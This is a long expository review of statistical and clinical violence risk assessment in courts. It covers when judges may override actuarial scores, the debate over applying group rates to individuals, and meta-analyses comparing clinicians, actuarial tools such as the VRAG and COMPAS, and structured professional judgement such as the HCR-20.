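Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg and is in a cast up to his hip. Anyone who knows this should predict that he will stay at home. A broken-leg case is one with a fact that is too rare to be included in the formula but decisive when it occurs.

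Some such facts bear on violence. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, doubt that many people would want a court to disregard a physical incapacity or a brain lesion because a score does not include it. Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind man in a wheelchair who lost his parole hearing in Louisiana, is an imperfect example, because his score forecast reoffending of any kind and his disabilities would prevent only some crimes.

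The professor's broken leg is an unusually clear example. An X-ray can prove the fracture, and we don't need psychological theory to work out that a man in a hip cast will probably miss the film. Marsh's letter is weaker evidence, because he may not have meant what he wrote. An assessor's sense that a prisoner "lacks remorse" is weaker still, because both the lack of remorse and its connection to violence are uncertain.

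Meehl warned that people who are allowed to set a formula aside for broken legs will see too many of them. Every case has something unusual about it, and an unusual fact is easily mistaken for a decisive one. Experience may not correct the habit. Imrey and Dawid point out that clinical judgement's apparent successes against the statistics tend to come to light more often than its failures. If a parole board keeps a low-scoring man in prison on a hunch, it will never find out whether he would have harmed anyone. If it releases him and he attacks someone, people will remember the warning signs.

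### When an override pays

Suppose first that the tool gives a yes-or-no answer and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a judge overrides the tool in 100 cases and the tool was wrong in 40 of them, the judge corrects 40 mistakes and makes 60 new ones. Overrides help only if the tool was wrong in more than half of those cases. That is difficult to achieve with a tool that is right 80% of the time, because the judge has to find a set of cases in which it is wrong more than two and a half times as often as usual.

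Needless detention and missed violence are seldom equally bad. The tool in the first section's example flagged 340 people, of whom 70 would be violent and 270 would not. If the two mistakes were equally bad, a judge should reverse all 340 flags, since most are wrong. A court that detains everyone flagged must think that missing a violent person is at least about 3.9 times as bad as detaining a peaceful one (270 divided by 70).

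In general, detention is worthwhile if

chance of violence × harm of a missed case > chance of no violence × harm of a needless detention.

The action threshold is the level of risk above which the court should detain. It equals the harm of a needless detention divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of missed violence. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If missed violence is one and a half times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%.

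Suppose the threshold is 40% and a defendant's score gives a 20% risk of violence, which favours release. The judge then learns a fact that the score does not include. How strong must that fact be to change the decision? Among 1,000 people with the same score, 200 will be violent and 800 will not. The table shows what happens if the fact is true of 40% of the violent group and of different shares of the non-violent group.

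| Share of peaceful people with the fact | Violent people with the fact | Peaceful people with the fact | Risk for a person with the fact | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 160 | 33% | Release |
| 15% | 80 | 120 | 40% | Either |
| 5% | 80 | 40 | 67% | Detain |

In the first row, the fact is twice as common among people who become violent, which is not enough to justify an override. The break-even point is in the second row, where the fact is 2.67 times as common. The same figure comes from dividing the odds for a 40% risk (40 to 60, or 0.67) by the odds for a 20% risk (20 to 80, or 0.25). If the score instead gave a 60% risk, a reassuring fact would have to be at least 2.25 times as common among people who stay peaceful to justify release.

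To judge whether a fact should change the estimate a score gives, a court has to compare people with the same score. Heavy drinkers may be several times as likely as other people to become violent, but if the score already includes drinking, a judge who adds it counts it twice. If two people have the same score and only one drinks heavily, they must differ on other items in the score that offset the drinking.

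The number of overrides that can help is also limited. Only 200 of these 1,000 people will be violent, and the overrides do more good than harm only if at least 40% of the people the judge detains are among those 200. Even a judge who detained all 200 could not usefully detain more than 500 people in total.

Marsh's starting risk is 8%, so for him to reach the same threshold, his letter would have to be about 7.7 times as common among low-scoring men who become violent as among those who do not. A letter containing a death threat, the target's address and a request for a rifle could well be that much more common, although nobody has measured it. The threshold should probably be lower too, because the letter suggests a murder within days, while the 8% covers any violence over seven years.

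### What a judge can add and what a judge can spoil

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, a judge might override a score because of private information, noise, or a different weighing of the recorded facts. Meehl's and Goldberg's arguments give little reason to trust a judge's weighing of those facts, so the case for allowing overrides depends mainly on private information.

In practice, private information and noise are hard to separate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse as an example of private information and demeanour as an example of noise, but a judge usually infers remorse from demeanour.

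Misreading a useful fact can make it useless. The strongest fact in the table is present in 40% of the violent group and 5% of the peaceful group, and it raises the risk to 67% when read correctly. If the judge misses it in one in five of the people who have it, and wrongly sees it in one in five of those who do not, the judge will see it in 88 people who become violent and 184 who do not. The risk among them is only 32%, which is below the threshold. Most of this drop in risk comes from peaceful people in whom the judge wrongly sees the fact.

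A judge may also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to forecasting. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) model a decision-maker who has private information but may want something different from the organisation that supplied the algorithm. An override may therefore reflect the judge's leniency or strictness, so it does not by itself show that the judge disputes the forecast.

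McLaughlin and Spiess also show that advice can work. In their online experiment, people made imaginary hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. They did best with one designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure, outperforming both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. But this result is not typical. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and the two together, and the combination did best in only 16.

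### From a group's rate to one person

Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke raised the best-known statistical objection to actuarial scores in 2007. (Hart also co-wrote the HCR-20.) Marsh's bin in the Ontario sample illustrates their argument. It contained 71 men with known outcomes, of whom six, or 8%, were violent again. Because another 71 men might have produced a different figure, Hart and his colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the group's true rate in 95% of samples. For this bin it runs from 4% to 17%.

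They then repeated the calculation as if the sample had contained one man instead of 71, and the interval widened to between 0% and 82%. They concluded that the margins of error made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals. If they were right, a court should not use the score even as advice. Mossman (2015) writes in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* that the argument perplexed or persuaded many psychologists and psychiatrists.

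The statisticians Imrey and Dawid reply that the second calculation is meaningless. The formula requires the number of people researchers followed, and a sample of one man cannot have a violence rate of 8%. Putting a smaller number into the formula also does not turn a statement about a group into a statement about one of its members.

Even a better formula could not show whether a group's rate of violence is also each member's own chance of being violent. Suppose that in one population, every offender has a 60% chance of being violent again. In another, 60% of offenders are certain to be violent again and 40% are certain not to be. If researchers pick two people at random from either population and follow them, there is a 36% chance that both will be violent, a 48% chance that only one will be and a 16% chance that neither will be. However many people the researchers follow, records with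 one outcome for each person cannot show which population those people came from.

Repeated observations could show a person's own risk. A doctor can estimate a patient's risk of migraine by counting past migraines, but a court cannot keep releasing a man to see how often he attacks somebody. With this kind of data, there is no way to calculate a margin of error for one person's own risk, so it is wrong to call that margin wide. The same is true of a clinician's forecast. Imrey and Dawid point out that a court that insisted on narrow margins for each individual would have to give up every method of risk assessment. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer structured judgement.

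The interval for the group is legitimate and can be narrowed. Hart and his colleagues treated each VRAG bin separately. Imrey and Dawid used the steady rise in violence from one bin to the next, and got an interval of 5% to 10% for Marsh's bin. Their method assumes that the rise follows a particular smooth curve. A larger sample would also narrow the interval.

Mossman uses a story about two sisters, Mary and Kathy, to explain why a group's rate matters in a decision about one person. The sisters bet on pennies drawn from nine jars, whose figures match those of the nine VRAG bins. In 111 draws from the fourth jar, 19 pennies came from the Denver mint, so Mary is willing to pay or accept 17 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny is from Denver. She cannot predict the next penny, but she only needs a fair price. Kathy knows that the share of Denver pennies rises from jar to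 jar, so she thinks 17 cents is a bargain. The sisters disagree, but neither would be better off ignoring the earlier draws.

Grove and Meehl gave a more violent example in 1996. A dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once and lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single bullet and the other with five. The prisoner would be foolish to think that playing only once makes the choice unimportant.

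Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, also consider instruments based on groups useful for assessing individuals.

Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who developed the VRAG, also replied. In *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (2008), they argued that the precision of an individual score should be measured by how much it would vary if someone scored the person again. By that measure, they wrote, there is less than a 5% chance that a VRAG score is out by more than one bin. This fits fairly well with the test of two raters described in the last section, but it measures only repeatability, and a perfectly repeatable score can still attach the wrong rate of violence to someone.

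In a published reply, Hart, Michie and Cooke quoted Grove and Meehl's admission that there is "a real problem, not a fallacious objection" in choosing which group to compare a person with. This part of the objection still holds. Marsh belongs both to the group of men who score −15 and to the group of men who have just written a detailed death threat, and only the first group has a known rate of violence. Mossman also concedes that the rate for a given score differs from place to place. These are good reasons to ask whether a group resembles the person in court, but not to ignore group rates altogether.

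### Replacing judgement or preventing violence

Quinsey and colleagues, who developed the VRAG, drew the strongest conclusion. As Viljoen and colleagues recount, they argued in 1998 that actuarial methods should completely replace existing practice, because clinical judgement was "too poor to risk contaminating the former with the latter". If a formula is more accurate on average, and people cannot tell which of their overrides will help, any override should be expected to reduce accuracy. On this view, allowing broken-leg exceptions does more harm than good, because people will also make them in cases that do not justify them.

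The second condition is the weak point, because the argument does not show that nobody can recognise a useful exception. A single type of fact that passes the 2.67 test would defeat a complete ban. Mossman is more moderate. He accepts that factors outside the instrument can affect risk, but says that people who want to adjust an estimate must show that their adjustments improve it. Imrey and Dawid take no side, and say that only evidence can settle whether such adjustments help.

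Developers of structured professional judgement tools object to both the goal and the method of actuarial scoring. They say an assessment should help to prevent violence as well as predict it. The VRAG might correctly identify a dangerous man, but a hospital cannot tell from his score whether to treat his drinking, move him to another town or warn his former wife.

Grove and Meehl had already answered a version of this argument. They wrote that anyone who chooses a treatment expects it to make a bad outcome less likely, and that this expectation is itself a prediction, which a formula could in principle make. They are right about the logic, but the VRAG gives one rate for each score, regardless of the plan that follows. A person has to choose the plan until somebody builds and tests a formula that compares plans.

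A court could use the score to set the level of risk and let the assessor decide what to do about it. This would preserve the formula's consistency and might work well in ordinary cases. It would be awkward in Marsh's case, because the plan depends on the letter, which the score leaves out. An assessor who had to accept that Marsh was low risk would find it hard to explain why the police should remove his brother's rifle.

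## Tools compared with unaided judgement

Researchers can test whether a fixed rule combines facts better than a person does by comparing their forecasts on the same cases. They have made such comparisons since Burgess's parole study of 1928. Most of the early comparisons did not concern violence, and many of those that did were poorly designed.

### Contests in many fields

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judgement with statistical prediction. In one, from 1943, Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of college grades with those of a formula. The counsellors interviewed new students and read their test scores, an eight-page questionnaire and an earlier interviewer's notes. The formula used only each student's aptitude score and high school record. Grove and Meehl report that it did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

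Meehl counted only one study in the clinicians' favour, and a critic showed in 1955 that the study's statistics exaggerated the difference, so the result was a tie. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties in the formula's favour, because formulas generally cost less to use. That makes sense for a college with thousands of applicants, but less so for a court, where a judge has to hear the case anyway.

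Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy, in their 2000 meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Grove and Meehl, who had published the main results in 1996, counted a study as a tie if the difference in accuracy was smaller than that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in eight, and 64 were ties. In other analyses of the data, formulas were clearly more accurate in as few as a third of the studies.

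In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less, so a lack of information does not explain why their predictions were less accurate. Training and experience made little difference. The eight studies in which clinicians did better came from a scattering of fields, so they do not identify any type of prediction that should be left to people.

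However, Grove's team left out some comparisons in which clinicians could skip the hard cases but the formula could not. This made the comparison fairer, but it means the results apply to people who must forecast every case. A judge with an advisory score could, for example, accept it in 95 cases and depart from it in five, and these studies did not test whether people can choose those five correctly.

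A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 67 studies. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, it found formulas 13% more accurate overall and 17% more accurate for violent or criminal behaviour. But Viljoen and colleagues, in their 2021 review, list only four studies behind the result for offending, with an average advantage of 0.17 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence "not overwhelming". They also found that the formulas' advantage shrank when clinicians knew the base rate, which suggests that a court could improve unstructured judgement a little by telling the assessor how common violence is.

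Hundreds of papers on risk assessment cite these two meta-analyses, but each meta-analysis included ten or fewer studies of offending. Those studies tested formulas that researchers had built for their own use, not the tools that courts buy.

### Forecasts of violence

In 1981 John Monahan reviewed the five studies that then existed on clinicians' forecasts of violence. He estimated that clinicians were right at best one time in three when they predicted that someone would be violent. Two years later, the American Psychiatric Association used the early findings to argue before the US Supreme Court that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness, but the court rejected the argument.

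Monahan's figure of one correct prediction in three means that most of the people whom clinicians called dangerous were not violent afterwards. It doesn't show whether the clinicians had any skill, because that depends on how common violence is in the group. If 10% of the group will be violent, picking people at random would be right one time in ten, and a psychiatrist who is right one time in three is doing more than three times as well. If 40% will be violent, the same psychiatrist is doing worse than chance. A 1974 law review article's comparison of psychiatric testimony to "flipping coins in the courtroom" is therefore misleading, since violence is much less common than heads.

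Mossman addressed this problem in 1994 by re-analysing earlier studies with the AUC, which does not depend on the base rate. Clinicians' predictions of violence had an average AUC of 0.67, which he described as modest but better than chance. Formulas averaged 0.89 on the people used to build them, but only 0.71 on new people. Their lead over clinicians therefore shrank from 0.22 to 0.04 on new people, a difference that was still statistically significant.

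Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in a study of psychiatric patients that Viljoen and colleagues consider rigorous, also found that clinicians predicted violence better than their reputation suggested. In 1996 Gardner, Lidz and others reported on 784 patients whose risk clinicians had rated on a five-point scale. A formula with six items, such as past violence, predicted violence over six months better than the clinicians did.

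Two later meta-analyses found clinicians less accurate than Mossman had. Bonta and colleagues (1998) studied offenders with mental disorders, and Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) studied people who had committed sexual offences. The table gives the average AUCs for violence reported by Viljoen and colleagues, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Meta-analysis | Unstructured judgement | Formula or tool |
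|---|---|---|
| Mossman | 0.67 (17) | 0.71 (14) |
| Bonta and colleagues | 0.55 (3) | 0.65 (8) |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon | 0.56 (7) | 0.71 (15) |

Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found a narrower gap for sexual offending, with 0.62 for unstructured judgement and 0.68 for actuarial instruments. Their figure of 0.71 for violence applies only to actuarial instruments that come with a table of expected reoffending rates. Tools that added up points but had no such table averaged 0.59 for violence in three studies, too close to the figure for unstructured judgement to show which is more accurate.

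### Two reviews, four years apart

The figures in each row of that table come largely from different studies, some of clinicians and others of tools. If the tool studies had longer follow-ups or included people who were easier to tell apart, the tools would look more accurate than clinicians even if they were not. A fair test needs forecasts from both clinicians and tools for the same people.

In their 2021 review, Viljoen and colleagues found nine earlier systematic reviews comparing structured with unstructured forecasts of offending, six of them meta-analyses. Only two, by Grove's and Ægisdóttir's teams, made direct comparisons, and these used research formulas. The two that examined real tools compared them with unstructured judgement only indirectly, so no review had directly tested courtroom tools against it.

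The team then assessed the 46 original studies of unstructured judgement that those reviews drew on. Nearly two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and only 12 compared a tool with unstructured judgement in the same sample. The team rated 41 of the 46 at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the design or analysis could have distorted the result.

In many of the studies, nobody was asked for a forecast. Fifteen used an explicit rating of risk, while 19 inferred one from a legal decision such as release. But a judge may think a man dangerous and still release him because the jail is full or his crime does not deserve more time. If the man then attacks someone, the release is counted as a mistaken forecast, although the judge made no forecast. Other studies used a general prognosis, or whether the patient had completed treatment. In four, the clinicians had results from a personality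 questionnaire or an inkblot test, so their judgement was not wholly unstructured.

Another difference is that most of the unstructured forecasts came from professionals handling real cases, whereas researchers made all the structured ratings purely for research. The professionals may have prevented some of the violence they forecast, which would make their forecasts look wrong, while researchers scoring old files prevented none. In the first section's example, successful supervision lowered the AUC by 0.09, nearly as much as the gap between clinicians and formulas in Bonta's meta-analysis.

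Some flaws made the formulas look better than they were. Nearly all the research formulas had been tested only on the people whose data were used to build them, the practice that produced Mossman's 0.89. The studies that compared a tool with unstructured judgement generally compared the two numbers without testing whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

Viljoen and colleagues still expected tools to be more accurate than unaided judgement, but they argued that people claimed this with more confidence than the evidence justified. They announced a new meta-analysis to test the claim.

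Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only studies that directly compared a tool with unstructured judgement, and registered their plan in advance. They found 31 such studies, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and any offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did. This advantage remained after the team accounted for risk of bias, and it held across populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

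This is the best evidence that scores beat unstructured judgement at forecasting violence, and it removes the main objection to the older reviews. With this many judgements, however, even a small difference could be statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it. An adjustment for bias compares stronger studies with weaker ones, so it cannot correct a flaw they all share. The result also concerns total scores, so it leaves open how well an assessor's summary risk rating would do, which the next section addresses.

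In a well-known 2014 critique, the legal scholar Sonja Starr wrote that people treated the superiority of risk assessment tools as "gospel" although there was "no persuasive evidence" that the tools predicted reoffending better than judges do. She argued that most studies comparing formulas with human judgement came from other fields, such as medical diagnosis and business failure. Even in those studies, she wrote, formulas did not always win, and their average advantage was not drastic.

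The 2025 meta-analysis answers the first of these points, since all its studies concern offending. It partly answers the second, because the advantage held in different settings. It does not refute her view that the lead is modest, and Mossman's gap of 0.04 supports that view. Her point about judges is harder to settle, because most research on unstructured judgement has studied clinicians, and a judge's decision to release somebody involves more than a forecast. A later section describes the methods economists have developed to compare judges' real decisions with algorithms.

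### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 Dressel and Farid questioned whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use, predicts reoffending better than lay people do. They recruited 400 people online, without requiring any experience of criminal justice. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime of any kind within two years. They were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS 65%.

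Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. The descriptions contained little except facts that predict reoffending well. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could improve, whereas judges and parole boards find out much later, if at all.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and randomly chose who would receive this feedback. They used the original data and three other datasets, one covering rearrest for violence in the same county. The table shows how often the forecasts were right. The figures with feedback come from each participant's last ten answers, to allow time for learning.

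| Outcome in Broward County | Base rate | People, with feedback | People, no feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Rearrest for violence | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

In the first row, people did almost as well without feedback, although summaries of this study often attribute the original near-tie to feedback. The big gap appeared when the outcome changed to rearrest for violence. Participants predicted far too many of these arrests, even though the researchers repeatedly told them that such arrests were uncommon. Feedback corrected much of this error, but not all.

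COMPAS's 89% in the table does not show much skill either. Only 11% of the defendants were rearrested for violence, so a rule predicting that none of them would be would have been right just as often. The people did worse than that rule mainly because they overestimated the risk, which is a failure of calibration. Lin and colleagues also compared how each method ranked the defendants, to find out which was better at telling higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

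The clearest difference came from a south-western state, where the outcome was a return to prison for any reason and 9% of the people in the data returned. The study compared participants with the LSI-R, which scores ten areas of a person's life, including criminal history, work and drinking. Some participants saw only the five basic facts, and others saw ten more, covering the same areas as the LSI-R. Lin and colleagues then looked at the half of the cases that each method rated riskiest. A random half would include about 50% of the people who returned to prison. The half chosen using the ratings of participants with all fifteen facts and no feedback included 58%, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for a statistical model that the researchers built.

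With only five facts, people ranked the cases about as well as the tools did. Extra information helped the statistical model but did little or nothing for the people. This casts doubt on the assumption that a judge will forecast better than a score because the judge knows more about the defendant. But the extra facts were ordinary risk factors, described briefly and consistently, and none was private or as striking as Marsh's letter. The experiment shows that people combine many ordinary facts badly, as Meehl had argued, but it doesn't show how they use a rare and decisive one. The participants were also members of the public who spent a few minutes assessing strangers. Professional judges might forecast better, or they might be more confident without being more accurate.

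### How accurate the tools are

A tool can be more accurate than unstructured judgement and still often be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite two recent reviews of the tools that courts use. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Fazel and colleagues (2022) found AUCs between 0.42 and 0.82 for nine tools used in sentencing. An AUC of 0.42 means that people who reoffended tended to score lower than people who did not. Results this extreme are more likely in small samples, and in studies of more than 500 people the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

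Courts use these tools to forecast missed hearings and reoffending of many kinds, so the ranges don't measure how accurately the tools predict violence. An earlier review by Fazel and colleagues (2012) is more useful for that. It covered 24,827 people in 13 countries, of whom 24% offended over an average of about four years, according to National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*. Palo Alto University reports that, with tools designed for violence, 41% of people classified as high risk committed a violent offence, while 91% of those classified as low risk did not.

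Of every 100 people these tools rated high risk, 59 were not recorded as violent afterwards. Monahan's estimate for clinicians implied at least 67. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* points out that false positives did most to discredit clinical forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and warns that simply calling modern tools more accurate is too optimistic. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the share of "high risk" labels that are correct rises with the base rate of violence. But a court that thought clinicians' false positives unacceptable in 1981 could reasonably object to the tools' false positives too.

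Published figures may also overstate how well the tools predict violence. Palo Alto University cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel in which studies co-written by a tool's designer reported about twice as much predictive validity as independent ones. None of the 25 studies co-written by a designer disclosed the conflict of interest. The designers may have used their tools more carefully than other people would, but in most court cases someone else will do the scoring.

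Forensic psychiatric services routinely use tools to assess patients' risk of violence. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, by Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, reports that the extent and quality of the evidence on how well these tools predict violence are uncertain. Calibration is especially hard to judge because, as Fazel and colleagues found in 2022, very few validation studies report it. Without that information, a court or hospital cannot tell whether a "high risk" person has a 10% or a 40% chance of being violent.

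A court could check a tool's calibration against its own records, but it would need a lot of cases. Suppose 40 people with the highest score were released and 12 were violent within a year. The observed rate is 30%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%. If the tool's manual gives a rate of 40%, the court cannot tell whether the manual is wrong. A small court might release only a handful of people with that score each year, and by the time it had enough cases, the tool, policing or local supervision might have changed.

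## Scores compared with structured professional judgement

The 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues found that risk assessment tools predicted offending better than unstructured judgement, but it tested total scores. An assessor who uses the HCR-20 instead gives the court a summary risk rating, which can imply a different level of risk from the total score, as it did for Marsh after his letter. The results for total scores may therefore not apply to the summary rating a judge hears.

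Two questions about structured professional judgement are easy to confuse. One is whether tools such as the HCR-20 predict violence as well as actuarial instruments such as the VRAG. The other is whether an assessor's summary risk rating is more accurate than the sum of that assessor's item ratings. A study that compares HCR-20 totals with VRAG scores can help answer only the first question, because neither number depends on the assessor's overall judgement.

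### Structured tools and actuarial tools

*Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk* (Guy, 2008) covers 113 reports on 104 separate samples of patients, offenders and others. Total scores were available for 93 of the samples but summary risk ratings for only 32, so most of the research had not tested the method as its designers intended it to be used. In 44 samples, researchers had also scored the same people on an actuarial instrument. The table gives the average AUCs from these comparisons, with "any antisocial behaviour" including non-violent offending.

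| Outcome | Samples with totals | SPJ total | Actuarial score | Samples with ratings | SPJ rating | Actuarial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any antisocial behaviour | 44 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Violence in general | 9 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Physical violence, including sexual | 20 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Physical violence, excluding sexual | 10 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

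Chance could explain all eight differences, and Guy concluded that neither approach was clearly superior. But that conclusion rests on 44 samples that compared one summed score with another. Only ten samples, with 1,031 people, compared an assessor's final rating with an actuarial score, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratings' AUC ran from 0.58 to 0.72. Ratings could be somewhat better or worse than actuarial scores, and there is even less evidence for violence specifically.

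Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) pooled 68 studies of 25,980 people. According to Chevalier, they too found that structured tools were about as accurate as actuarial ones, and that the SAVRY, the guide for adolescents, was more accurate than comparable actuarial instruments. But they did not report ratings and totals separately, and five of 27 samples had used only the total.

More recent reviews have found similar results. In the 2023 review of forensic psychiatric patients by Ogonah and colleagues, the HCR-20 Version 3 and the original VRAG each had an average AUC of 0.69. Au and colleagues, who quote these figures, pooled 15 studies of the VRAG-R with 3,932 people and found an AUC of 0.72 for violent reoffending. This does not show that the VRAG-R is better, because the confidence intervals for all three tools overlap and the figures come from different groups of people. Au and colleagues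 rated all 15 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of how researchers analysed the data. They also call the HCR-20 an actuarial tool at one point, which shows how easily people can treat its total score as the whole method.

One reason for the near-tie may be that the tools measure much the same things. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) describes an experiment in which Kroner, Mills and Reddon picked items at random from the most commonly used risk scales. The random selections predicted reoffending of any kind as accurately as the established scales did, so small differences between published instruments probably do not matter much.

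The choice of items seems to matter more for violence in the near future. Au and colleagues found two studies of violence inside hospitals, both by Hogan and Olver, and the VRAG-R did not predict violence in either. For the earlier study, which followed 90 patients and appeared in 2016, Chevalier reports AUCs of 0.76 for the HCR-20 Version 3 total and 0.75 for the assessor's rating. The HCR-20 probably did better because it covers current symptoms and impulsivity as well as history, while the VRAG-R's items cover only history. But the total did as well as the rating, so the HCR-20's advantage seems to have come from its list of factors, not from the assessor's judgement.

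All these figures measure how well the tools rank people by risk. A court that needs a probability has to use an actuarial instrument, because structured judgement gives only a summary rating such as "high", which does not correspond to any particular rate of violence. *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* (Helmus, 2021) gives the example of Washington state, where detaining a sexual offender after his sentence requires a risk of more than 50%. However, the printed probabilities are the least dependable part of an actuarial tool. On the Static-99R, an actuarial tool for sexual reoffending, men with the same score reoffended at different rates in different samples, and researchers do not fully understand why. Only two of the 15 VRAG-R studies reported a statistical test of calibration.

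### The assessor's rating and the sum of the items

If judgement adds noise, as Meehl's argument implies, the summary rating should be less accurate than the total. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 meta-analysis of sexual reoffending seems to support this. It measured accuracy with *d*, the difference in average score between people who reoffended and people who did not, in standard deviations. Chevalier gives the average *d* as 0.67 for actuarial tools, 0.66 for the totals of structured tools and 0.46 for their summary ratings. If scores follow a bell curve, these correspond to AUCs of about 0.68, 0.68 and 0.63.

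The 2007 version of the review gives reasons to be cautious about that gap. Its category for totals also included other theory-based checklists that were not designed for structured judgement. Its average for final ratings was 0.42 from only five studies, and 0.57 when a sixth, an outlier, was included. The ratings and the totals came largely from different offenders.

Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found five studies in which the same assessors had rated the items and then given an overall judgement. The overall judgements did slightly better than the item totals, with an average *d* of 0.93 against 0.82, though the difference was not statistically significant. Judgements did better in three studies and totals in two. In both of the latter, the assessors were master's students with little experience. This could mean that experience makes judgement worth adding, but the evidence is weaker than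 five separate studies would provide, because the offenders in one of the three studies that favoured judgements were a subset of those in one of the two that favoured totals.

For psychiatric inpatients, O'Shea and colleagues (2013) found a much bigger advantage for judgement. They pooled 20 studies of the HCR-20 and aggression in hospital. Chevalier reports their average *d* as 1.16 for summary ratings and 0.65 for total scores, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.79 and 0.68. O'Shea and colleagues did not directly test the difference.

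Judgement could plausibly work well on a ward because staff get quick feedback, but later results do not fit this explanation. Helmus cites research by Kahneman and Klein, who concluded that experts do well when their environment is predictable, they have plenty of practice and they quickly find out whether they were right. A nurse who expects a patient to attack someone this week will soon know, while a parole assessor rarely learns what happened to a prisoner. Yet in a 2015 study by O'Shea and others, the HCR-20 total had an AUC of 0.62 for physical violence among 504 patients without an intellectual disability, compared with 0.56 for the rating. Among 109 patients with an intellectual disability, both had an AUC of 0.61.

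Chevalier's 2017 meta-analysis is the most useful evidence on this question because it included only samples in which the same people had both a structured professional judgement rating and a total score. It covered 69 samples with 10,871 people. The outcome was violence in 42 samples and mostly sexual offending or aggression in the others. The average AUC was 0.701 for the ratings and 0.698 for the total scores.

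The two measures differed significantly in only eight samples, when chance alone would have produced about four. Ratings were better in five of the eight and totals in three. At one extreme, in a master's thesis on 108 adolescents, the SAVRY's total had an AUC of 0.70 for violent reoffending and the rating had an AUC of 0.89. At the other, in a study of 613 people, the HCR-20's total had an AUC of 0.68 for verbal aggression and the rating had an AUC of only 0.58. Differences between ratings and totals varied more from sample to sample than chance would explain, so judgement probably helps in some places and does harm in others. Of the characteristics Chevalier examined, only sample size helped to explain the variation, and larger samples tended to favour the total.

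These results give little support to the claim that adding judgement to a structured tool makes it less accurate, or to the claim that clinicians who consider how the facts fit together rank people by risk better, on average, than someone who adds up the ratings.

### How two equally accurate measures can improve each other

Each measure can add information even when the two are equally accurate. Suppose a court has a score and an assessor's rating for each of the 1,000 people in the first section's example, 100 of whom will be violent. The score and the rating each flag 70 of the violent people and 270 of the others, so each has an AUC of 0.70. They usually flag the same people, but they differ on some.

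| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total | Share violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 64 | 210 | 274 | 23% |
| Only the score flags | 6 | 60 | 66 | 9% |
| Only the rating flags | 6 | 60 | 66 | 9% |
| Neither flags | 24 | 570 | 594 | 4% |

A court that knows only that the score flagged someone should put the risk at 21%. If it also knows the rating, it can divide the 340 people the score flagged into 274 with a risk of 23% and 66 with a risk of 9%. Ranking everyone by the number of flags gives an AUC of about 0.73, higher than either measure gives alone.

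The improvement from combining a score with structured professional judgement depends on how often the two disagree. If they flagged exactly the same people, the second would add nothing. If they were just as accurate but both flagged only 55 of the violent people and 150 of the others, ranking people by how many of the two methods flagged them would give an AUC of about 0.76.

Researchers call this improvement incremental validity, and Chevalier tested for it in 23 samples with 3,684 people. Among people with the same total, each step up in the rating, from low to moderate or from moderate to high, multiplied the odds of the outcome by 1.96. Each extra point on the total multiplied the odds by 1.09 among people with the same rating. One step up in the rating therefore raised the odds about as much as eight extra points on the total.

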